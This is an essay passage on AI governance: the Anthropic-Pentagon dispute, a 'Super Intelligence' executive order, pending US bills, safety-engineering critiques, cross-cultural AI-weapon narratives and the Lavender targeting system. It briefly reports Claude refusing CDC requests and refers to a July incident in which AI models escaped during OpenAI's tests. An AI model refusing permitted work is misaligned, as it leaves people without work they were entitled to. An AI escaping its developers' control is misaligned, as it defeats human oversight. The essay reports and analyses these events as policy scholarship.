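Trump wrote that Anthropic was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". He was describing the manufacturer the way most stories about AI describe the machine, and the remedy was to give the military unrestricted use of the machine. Hegseth presented the troops and the president's right to command them as what needed protection. Amodei spoke of "America's warfighters and civilians", fundamental liberties and democratic values. He also began his statement with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, so he wasn't against existential language or military AI.

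Hegseth and Amodei both claimed to protect American soldiers and democracy. Hegseth took democracy to mean that an elected president, not "unelected tech executives," decides how to fight, while Amodei took it to mean limits on what a government may do to its own citizens. Both sides also started from the premise that AI models are unreliable. Michael called the models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and concluded that their maker should have no say over their use, whereas Amodei concluded that the maker should rule out two uses.

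Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, took up Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This fear reverses the danger in *The Terminator*, because people die when the machine stops. The fear has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused certain requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But the Pentagon used a version made for national security work, and it tests each new model before using it.

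Fifteen groups filed briefs in Washington on Anthropic's side, among them Catholic theologians, former military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government. The number of briefs doesn't show who was right, and Thayer's argument is a serious one. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that uncertainty follows if a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

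The best evidence for his side is Michael's sworn account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic later said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". This distinction is smaller than it sounds, because a rule about an area of use also decides the individual cases within it. Still, a buyer who knows the rule in advance can choose another supplier before an emergency.

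People outside the United States hardly figured in the dispute. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and his limit on surveillance protected only Americans. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". The "civilians" he mentioned may include foreigners, but he did not say so.

### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that deciding what to call an AI system can be part of a struggle over who controls it. He separates commercial systems, which answer to customers and regulators, from those that states build for war and intelligence, which answer to a chain of command. He expects governments and companies to fight over which systems belong in which category. The dispute over Claude shows why. The Pentagon was using a close relative of a commercial product, and the Pentagon and Anthropic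 fought over whose rules applied under the contract.

On September 29, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump issued an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new name applies to all AI and leaves the legal definition unchanged. A 2020 federal law, for example, defines AI broadly enough to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Agencies could therefore call a program that sorts incoming mail "Super Intelligence". The administration had done something similar in September 2025. As Lin noted, the name "Department of War" comes from an executive order issued that month, whereas Congress named the Department of Defense in 1949.

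Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than people at nearly everything. In 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell wanted governments to prohibit such systems. If officials use the word for every chatbot and mail sorter, warnings about superintelligence become harder to understand, and an assurance that "Super Intelligence" is safe could refer to almost any AI system. It is too early to tell whether the public will adopt the new usage.

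The same day, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. One of the six is Anthropic, which Trump had called out of control in February. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies will have to choose their own auditors before those standards are settled.

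Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the word in a sense closer to its older one when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that September. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of precursors matters most in practice. A ban on finished superintelligence alone might come too late, because people who fear such a system doubt that anyone could control it once it existed. But the earlier the warning signs a law covers, the more ordinary products it prohibits. The libertarian magazine Reason makes that objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

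In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is easier to describe than superintelligence, but programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI help to allow. Sanders continued to make the broader claim and, according to Newsweek, called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

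### Three bills and a lawsuit

By December 4, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary removed "safety" from the name of the department's AI institute in 2025. Each would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

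Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could use it to block a model, but developers would know less in advance about what counts as dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That puts the burden on the developer, but approval at release would not by itself have prevented the July intrusion, in which the models escaped during OpenAI's own tests.

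The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to dealing with that problem, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. That liability would let a company in Hugging Face's position sue without having to persuade a regulator that it had suffered a serious harm. Most of the draft's measures would not start for eighteen months.

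On November 12, the nonprofit consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

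The tactic is clever because the companies can hardly call their own executives' warnings absurd. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A warning can show that an executive knew of a possible danger, but it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, for the same reason that the signatures were in 2023. The plaintiffs also face an ordinary legal obstacle, since private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property. If the plaintiffs win, other executives may decide not to voice their fears, which would undo part of what the organizers of the 2023 statement achieved.

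### How safe is safe enough?

Amodei wrote that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he gave no figure for how reliable it would need to be. The Pentagon's standard, lawfulness, doesn't provide one either. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think such gaps let the wrong people decide how much danger is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to set that level themselves. Their citations for the arms-race argument include a newspaper article that Amodei co-wrote in January 2025.

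Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, and who helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how often a machine will fail and how many people it will hurt from society's job of deciding, through its representatives, how much of that harm to accept in return for the benefits. He thought that a society is becoming autocratic when technical experts make that decision too.

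Once there is a limit, engineers turn it into a target for each safety function. Khlaaf and West reproduce a standard scale with four levels, and "reliable enough" could mean any of them until someone chooses one. At the lowest level, a function fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, at most once in ten thousand times. Suppose an armed drone must break off its attack whenever a child comes into view, and this happens a thousand times in a war. The drone would attack anyway between ten and a hundred times at the lowest level, and probably never at the highest.

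Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies borrow engineers' words without the substance. A safety case, for example, is an argument backed by evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers write one to show that they have met a target, but Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set the target. Companies also promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or say how unlikely such an event must be.

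They object to general tests for a similar reason. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles is likewise weak evidence of whether it can safely help choose targets. They report that the Israeli army has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly.

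They also blame the new vocabulary for making safety easy to mock. In Paris, JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and then praised "reliable power plants", although power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety.

This argument is strong for weapons, where the use is known and people can count the failures. But the history is more complicated than Khlaaf and West suggest. Starr, an engineer, measured risk but also proposed a limit for nuclear power of about a hundred deaths a year per million people. The method also needs failure rates, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a model escaping its developers' control. Khlaaf and West treat worries about what AI systems might do on their own as speculative. The July intrusion has made that position harder to defend, although OpenAI's mistakes were also the kind that traditional safety engineering is meant to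 catch.

Developers can reply that outsiders often lack the access and expertise to judge the most advanced systems. The Anthropic case gives this some support. Michael's memo warned of "backdoors", but the government later backed away from the idea that Anthropic could access deployed models, which a better-informed official might never have raised. Khlaaf and West themselves note that corporate secrecy and military classification keep independent experts out. But a legislature can order companies to give outsiders access, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose, and a regulator can hire experts, though many will have worked for the companies they inspect. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in July without having built them.

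Companies don't have all the relevant knowledge either, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Even an engineer who knew exactly how often Claude would mistake a farmer for a soldier would have done only the first of Starr's two jobs.

### Who has a seat

The table compares who would judge the danger under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who judges the danger | Who else can act |
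|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" | Military officials, within the law | Congress, by changing the law |
| Anthropic's two exceptions | The company | The Pentagon, by buying elsewhere |
| White House accord | The companies and auditors they hire | The White House, by public pressure |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | States with stricter laws |
| MONITOR Act | The same, before release | States with stricter laws |
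| SAFE AI Act | The same, with evaluators inside companies | States, and injured third parties in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the text of the ban | A new federal department |
| November lawsuit | A judge | The nonprofits that sued |

Khlaaf and West want governments to bring civil society, legislatures and judges together to agree on how much risk is tolerable. The bills partly meet that standard, because voters elect Congress and can remove its members, but the accord barely does, since companies and the White House agreed on it between themselves. The bills' main provisions don't seem to give a role to the soldiers who would have to rely on these systems, or to people whom the police or a welfare office might use them to judge.

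Foreigners are not represented in any of these arrangements, although American companies sell AI to much of the world and American weapons are almost always aimed at foreigners. Foreign governments can take part in the Geneva talks, where the United States proposed in November that any rules on autonomous weapons be optional.

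## Stories from outside the English-speaking West

Apart from Karel Čapek's Czech play, nearly all the stories people cite in arguments about AI weapons come from the United States or Britain. Research on India and Japan shows that these stories have spread widely, but also that people can oppose armed machines without paying much attention to robot uprisings. Some Indigenous scholars raise the more basic objection that, for their peoples, the end of a world has already happened.

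### Robots in Indian films

In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's collection, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan report on a survey of 510 adults in India, which the polling company YouGov carried out in January 2023. Bode had also looked for the *Terminator* films' stories in American diplomatic papers. For the survey, she and her colleagues reworded four of the eight stories about AI from the "Scary Robots" research to be about weapons. The table summarizes each story and gives the share of respondents who said it had influenced their thinking most.

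| Story | What AI does in it | Most influential |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Makes weapons smarter, so that they can protect or attack their creators | 35% |
| Uprising | Becomes a malevolent superintelligence and overthrows its creators | 25% |
| Alienation | Raises doubts about what it means to be human and whether a machine could learn it | 19% |
| Gratification | Offers people friendship, service and protection | 16% |

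Seventy-seven per cent of respondents (395 people) were familiar with the dominance story, and about 60 per cent were familiar with each of the other three. Only 5 per cent said none of the four had influenced them.

These survey results are weaker evidence of Hollywood's reach than they seem, partly because the questionnaire was in English, which roughly one Indian in ten speaks. Bode and Mohan acknowledge that English-educated city dwellers may feel part of the English-speaking world. The dominance story is also hardly a story, since anyone who has read about drones in a newspaper could say they knew that AI makes weapons smarter. Bode and Mohan class it as hopeful, although its wording mentions attacks on the weapons' own creators.

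Respondents could also add stories missing from the list, and many named Indian films. The most popular were *Enthiran* (2010), known in Hindi as *Robot*, its sequel *2.0* (2018) and the superhero film *Ra.One* (2011). In *Robot*, the scientist Vaseegaran builds a humanlike machine, Chitti, to replace Indian soldiers. After he gives it emotions, it falls in love with his fiancée, and he takes it apart. A rival scientist rebuilds it with a red chip that makes it malicious. Chitti kills the rival, makes an army of copies and fights government troops until Vaseegaran removes the chip. In the sequel, he reactivates Chitti to defend a city against a swarm of mobile phones brought to life by the spirit of a dead ornithologist.

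*Robot* clearly owes something to *Frankenstein*, but it gives a reason for the uprising, which most robot films don't. Chitti, the robot, attacks people because a man altered it and becomes safe again once somebody reverses the change, so whether it threatens or protects people depends on who last modified it.

A few respondents named the *Mahabharata*, an ancient epic about a dynastic war. Bode and Mohan assume they were thinking of weapons such as the Sudarshana Chakra, a discus that finds its target by itself and returns to its owner, the god Krishna. It draws its power from Krishna and obeys him completely. Armies hope to buy roughly this kind of weapon, one that chooses its own path but can't disobey.

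Indian respondents were more positive about military AI than those in other countries. One wrote that it was "very helpful to our Indian Army". In a 2020 poll by Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, India was the only country where a majority, 56 per cent, supported autonomous weapons. Bode and Mohan suggest that border conflicts with neighbouring countries may be one reason.

Many people in India seem to worry about AI in general while wanting their army to have it. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 45 per cent of respondents in India's big cities thought AI posed a serious threat to society, compared with 36 per cent in Australia and 28 per cent in Singapore. Awareness probably explains part of the gap with Australia, since 95 per cent of the Indian respondents had heard of AI but only 65 per cent of the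 Australians had. If everyone who called AI a threat had heard of it, the figures among people who knew about AI would be 47 per cent in India and 55 per cent in Australia.

The survey provides little evidence about whether films caused any of these opinions. Although 57 per cent said fiction had influenced their views on regulating armed AI, half of all respondents answered "I don't know" when asked to explain how. Another 15 per cent gave unusable answers, some apparently written by an AI.

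### Astro Boy and the Terminator in Japan

People often say that the West fears robots while Japan loves them. In 2015 the newspaper *Yomiuri* pointed out that AI and humans are usually enemies in Western films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, while Japanese audiences grew up with robots as friends. The best known is Astro Boy, or Tetsuwan Atomu, a robot boy that Tezuka Osamu created for a comic in the early 1950s.

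Bernhard Seidl, who teaches Japanese studies in Vienna, examined 171 articles on autonomous weapons that *Yomiuri* and two other national newspapers published between 2013 and April 2023. He found the term "killer robot" in almost half of them, usually without quotation marks. About a third mentioned science fiction, most often the Terminator. Japanese journalists had adopted both the campaign's label and the American film associated with it, despite their country's supposed love of robots.

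Japanese campaigners use similar images. The aid group AAR Japan, a founding member of the international campaign, produced a school booklet called *We Don't Need "Killer Robots" in This World!* Its cover shows a humanoid robot with red eyes and a smoking gun. The peace group Peace Boat put pictures of existing machines on the cover of its manga on the subject, but titled it *Are the Killer Robots Coming?!* Campaigners against a future weapon have to rely more on imagined scenes than campaigners against landmines, who could show people what the weapons had done.

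Some Japanese experts dislike comparisons between AI weapons and the Terminator. The political scientist Satō Heigo supports international talks on the weapons but complains that the Terminator is "too unrealistic and only stirring up fear". Politicians use the image anyway, including Kōno Tarō, who brought it up as foreign minister in 2019 to illustrate the risks of AI weapons.

Newspapers usually present Astro Boy as the Terminator's opposite. In 2003 a writer in the newspaper *Asahi* imagined him screaming "Don't use robots like that!" at the idea of robots in combat. But Tezuka gave him machine guns in his hips and the ability to tell good people from bad, which makes him an odd pacifist. He is an autonomous weapon with a good character, which is roughly what supporters of such weapons promise, so he could be as useful to a Japanese army recruiter as to a peace campaigner.

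Seidl finds little evidence that people in Japan are unusually fond of real robots. Japan's reputation for loving robots seems to come largely from Astro Boy's popularity after the Second World War. Japanese governments have long planned to put robots in nursing homes, but few homes use them and care workers have generally disliked them.

The survey that covered India also reached 508 people in Japan, 508 in France and 511 in the United States. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. The uprising story had little influence in Japan, where 34 per cent of respondents said that none of the four stories had affected their thinking. Yet the Japanese respondents' comments on armed AI were overwhelmingly negative. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, about 59 per cent of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared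 with 55 per cent in the United States.

The results show that Astro Boy has not made people in Japan welcome armed robots, and their opposition doesn't seem to depend on *The Terminator*. Many Japanese respondents were unsure about their answers, and Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers in surveys. This tendency could hide some of the films' influence, but it is unlikely to explain the opposition.

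Japan's history after 1945 is a more likely explanation. The country's constitution renounces war, and in 1950 its national science council declared that it would never pursue research for war. Some survey respondents objected to war itself and did not distinguish between weapons with and without AI. The government has had to justify military technology to this public. It says it has no plans for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it also stresses the shortage of young recruits and the value of robots in nursing and disaster relief. The image of the friendly robot is useful to officials who don't want to rule out military uses.

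In all four countries, respondents worried about a machine uprising, but also about malfunctions and people using AI for bad purposes. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may be less influential than many assume. The war in Ukraine may reduce its influence further. Seidl counted 22 articles on autonomous weapons in the year after the invasion, many of them about drones that soldiers were using.

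### What China puts on display

Bode and her colleagues had planned to survey China and Russia as well, but YouGov did not get the necessary permission from the authorities. Any claim about how people in "the East" imagine armed AI therefore lacks comparable survey data from its largest military power.

Thomas Christian Bächle and Xiran Liu argue that public talk about military AI in China is partly a performance meant to impress people at home and abroad. The government does not have to justify its weapons to voters, so what officials and state media choose to show is a poor guide to what it is building and better evidence of how it wants others to see it.

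Bächle and Liu give a robot dog as an example of the display of power. It carried an automatic rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia in 2024, and European and American news outlets reported on it. Targeting software may matter more in a war, but an army can't show it off on camera. Viewers abroad who had seen the doglike killer robot in *Black Mirror* presumably understood the threat without explanation.

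Chinese policies display responsibility through principles, promising safe, fair and transparent AI in much the same words as European and American policies. Bächle and Liu doubt that China keeps these promises, because it lacks effective oversight and a civil society that could insist on them. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons, offered in Geneva in 2018, raises the same doubt.

Bächle and Liu acknowledge that Western governments also put on displays of both kinds. They are wary of casting China as the villain and of explaining everything by a contrast between Confucian harmony and Western individualism. Chinese officials worry that new technology could upset social stability, and recent studies have found Chinese citizens fairly critical of AI, especially over disinformation and lost jobs. These concerns do not fit the picture of China as a country with no fear of machines.

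### Worlds that have already ended

In the stories from India, Japan and China, the great danger still lies in the future. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask of the popular literature on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They argue that its writers speak of humanity but are mainly concerned with securing a future for white people, and they contrast it with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour.

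The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte makes a related argument about climate change in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018). Many of the things other people dread, such as ruined ecosystems, forced migration and economic collapse, have already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonial rule. Whyte's *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019) recounts how the United States forced some Potawatomi in the nineteenth century to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. In For The Wild's *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, he said that his ancestors would have thought today's landscape as extreme a dystopia as those in many Hollywood films.

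On this view, the Potawatomi already live in a post-apocalyptic story. A warning that places the catastrophe in the future leaves out what they have lost and who took it. *Earth beyond repair*, by Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan, makes a similar point about American disaster films. When a flood or a nuclear war threatens everyone, the disaster looks like the result of human frailty in general, so no particular government or company has to answer for it.

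It also leaves out what survivors know. Whyte describes a way of thinking in which people ask how their ancestors and descendants would judge the present. The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, use one word, *aanikoobijigan*, for both ancestor and descendant. Whyte suspects that the loss of trust and consent between peoples, and of women's authority, would strike his ancestors more than the loss of particular plants and animals. His example of people acting on such judgements is the Menominee of Wisconsin, who began a timber business in the 1850s, after the United States had confined them to a fraction of their land. They meant the business to keep the forest alive for later generations, and it still does.

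Whyte cites the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that a Western middle class "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". If she is right, someone can sincerely promise to save humanity while picturing mainly people like themselves. Whyte sees the same habit in the film *Avatar*, in which an outsider becomes the hero of the people he has come to help.

People who warn of extinction can make a strong reply that it would kill the Potawatomi along with everyone else, and that surviving one catastrophe does not make the next one less likely. Colonial history even gives some support to the fear of advanced AI, because it shows what can happen when a more powerful newcomer has its own plans for the land. Whyte does not deny that climate change is dangerous, and he praises the Menominee for preparing for it.

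This reply works for extinction, but less well for the other half of the usual definition of existential risk, a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, because somebody has to decide what those prospects are. Whyte quotes an estimate that colonization led to the deaths of 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas, about a tenth of everyone then alive. By the usual definition this was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity as a whole recovered and grew. People who study existential risk would surely call it a horror, but a government that counted only threats to the whole species could accept a plan that destroyed a people, as long as enough others survived.

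The question "whose world?" is therefore most useful for judging remedies. When a government argues that it must win an AI race to save humanity, people can ask who would live near the data centres, whose land the mines would take and who would control the winning system. The answers will differ between peoples even if they all face the same risk of extinction.

Scholars disagree about whether the language of apocalypse is worth keeping. *Apocalypse from below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among writers who think it encourages authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but also describes a recent effort by political theorists to reclaim it. Chipato and Chandler suspect that the hopeful Indigenous, Black and decolonial visions of the future offered as an alternative can slip back into the modern forms of governance and discipline they were supposed to replace.

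### Lavender and the people who command it

For many people in Gaza, the catastrophe is recent or ongoing. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli army began a war that has killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Software helped the army choose whom and what to attack.

Lavender is software that reportedly scores residents on how likely they are to be militants. According to Kellman and Bahr, it uses machine learning to search intelligence databases for features its users specify, and so narrows lists of potential targets.

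The most detailed account appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, although the army knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. Some officers spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The sources also said that commanders had allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

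If these figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At twenty seconds a name, one officer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Not everyone on the list was attacked, and outsiders cannot question the people who supplied the figures.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said in 2024 that it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. According to Kellman and Bahr, the military says analysts work with high-ranking officers to examine each target independently, and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians as international law requires.

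In both accounts, a person checked the output of the Lavender software before a bombing, so neither describes an autonomous weapon. The accounts disagree about how carefully that person checked and how much the result depended on the software. Nobody has suggested that Lavender escaped its users' control.

Some people called it Skynet anyway. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who announced that "Skynet is Here" under the pleasant name of Lavender. Comparisons with the *Terminator* films are not always meant as criticism. *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes a viewer of footage on the Israeli military's YouTube page who wrote "Wow! modern warfare" and likened it to a scene from *The Terminator*. That comment could easily be admiration.

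The nickname reflects unease about a machine that ranks people for killing. But if the officers' account is accurate, people made the decisions that mattered most in Gaza. They chose the data and the score at which a resident became a target, and they decided how long a check should take and how many bystanders could die. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed the number of bystander deaths they allowed. Bode and colleagues argue more generally that stories about superintelligent machines hide the human decision-makers and corporate interests behind real systems.

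Calling the system "Skynet" also gives the army an easy defence. A spokesman can reply that an officer approves every target, which may be true but does not address the charge that the approval took twenty seconds.

People decided what to do with the names, but blaming only the commanders would leave out the software's role. Without the software, analysts could not have produced such a long list so quickly, and a tired officer may trust a number more than a colleague's hunch.

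Residents of Gaza can't contest a score they have never seen. Like the women in Lene Hansen's example, those in the greatest danger may be the least able to speak about it. To find out why a particular person died, an investigator would need the strike log, the cut-off score in force that day and the name of the officer who approved the attack, all of which the army holds.
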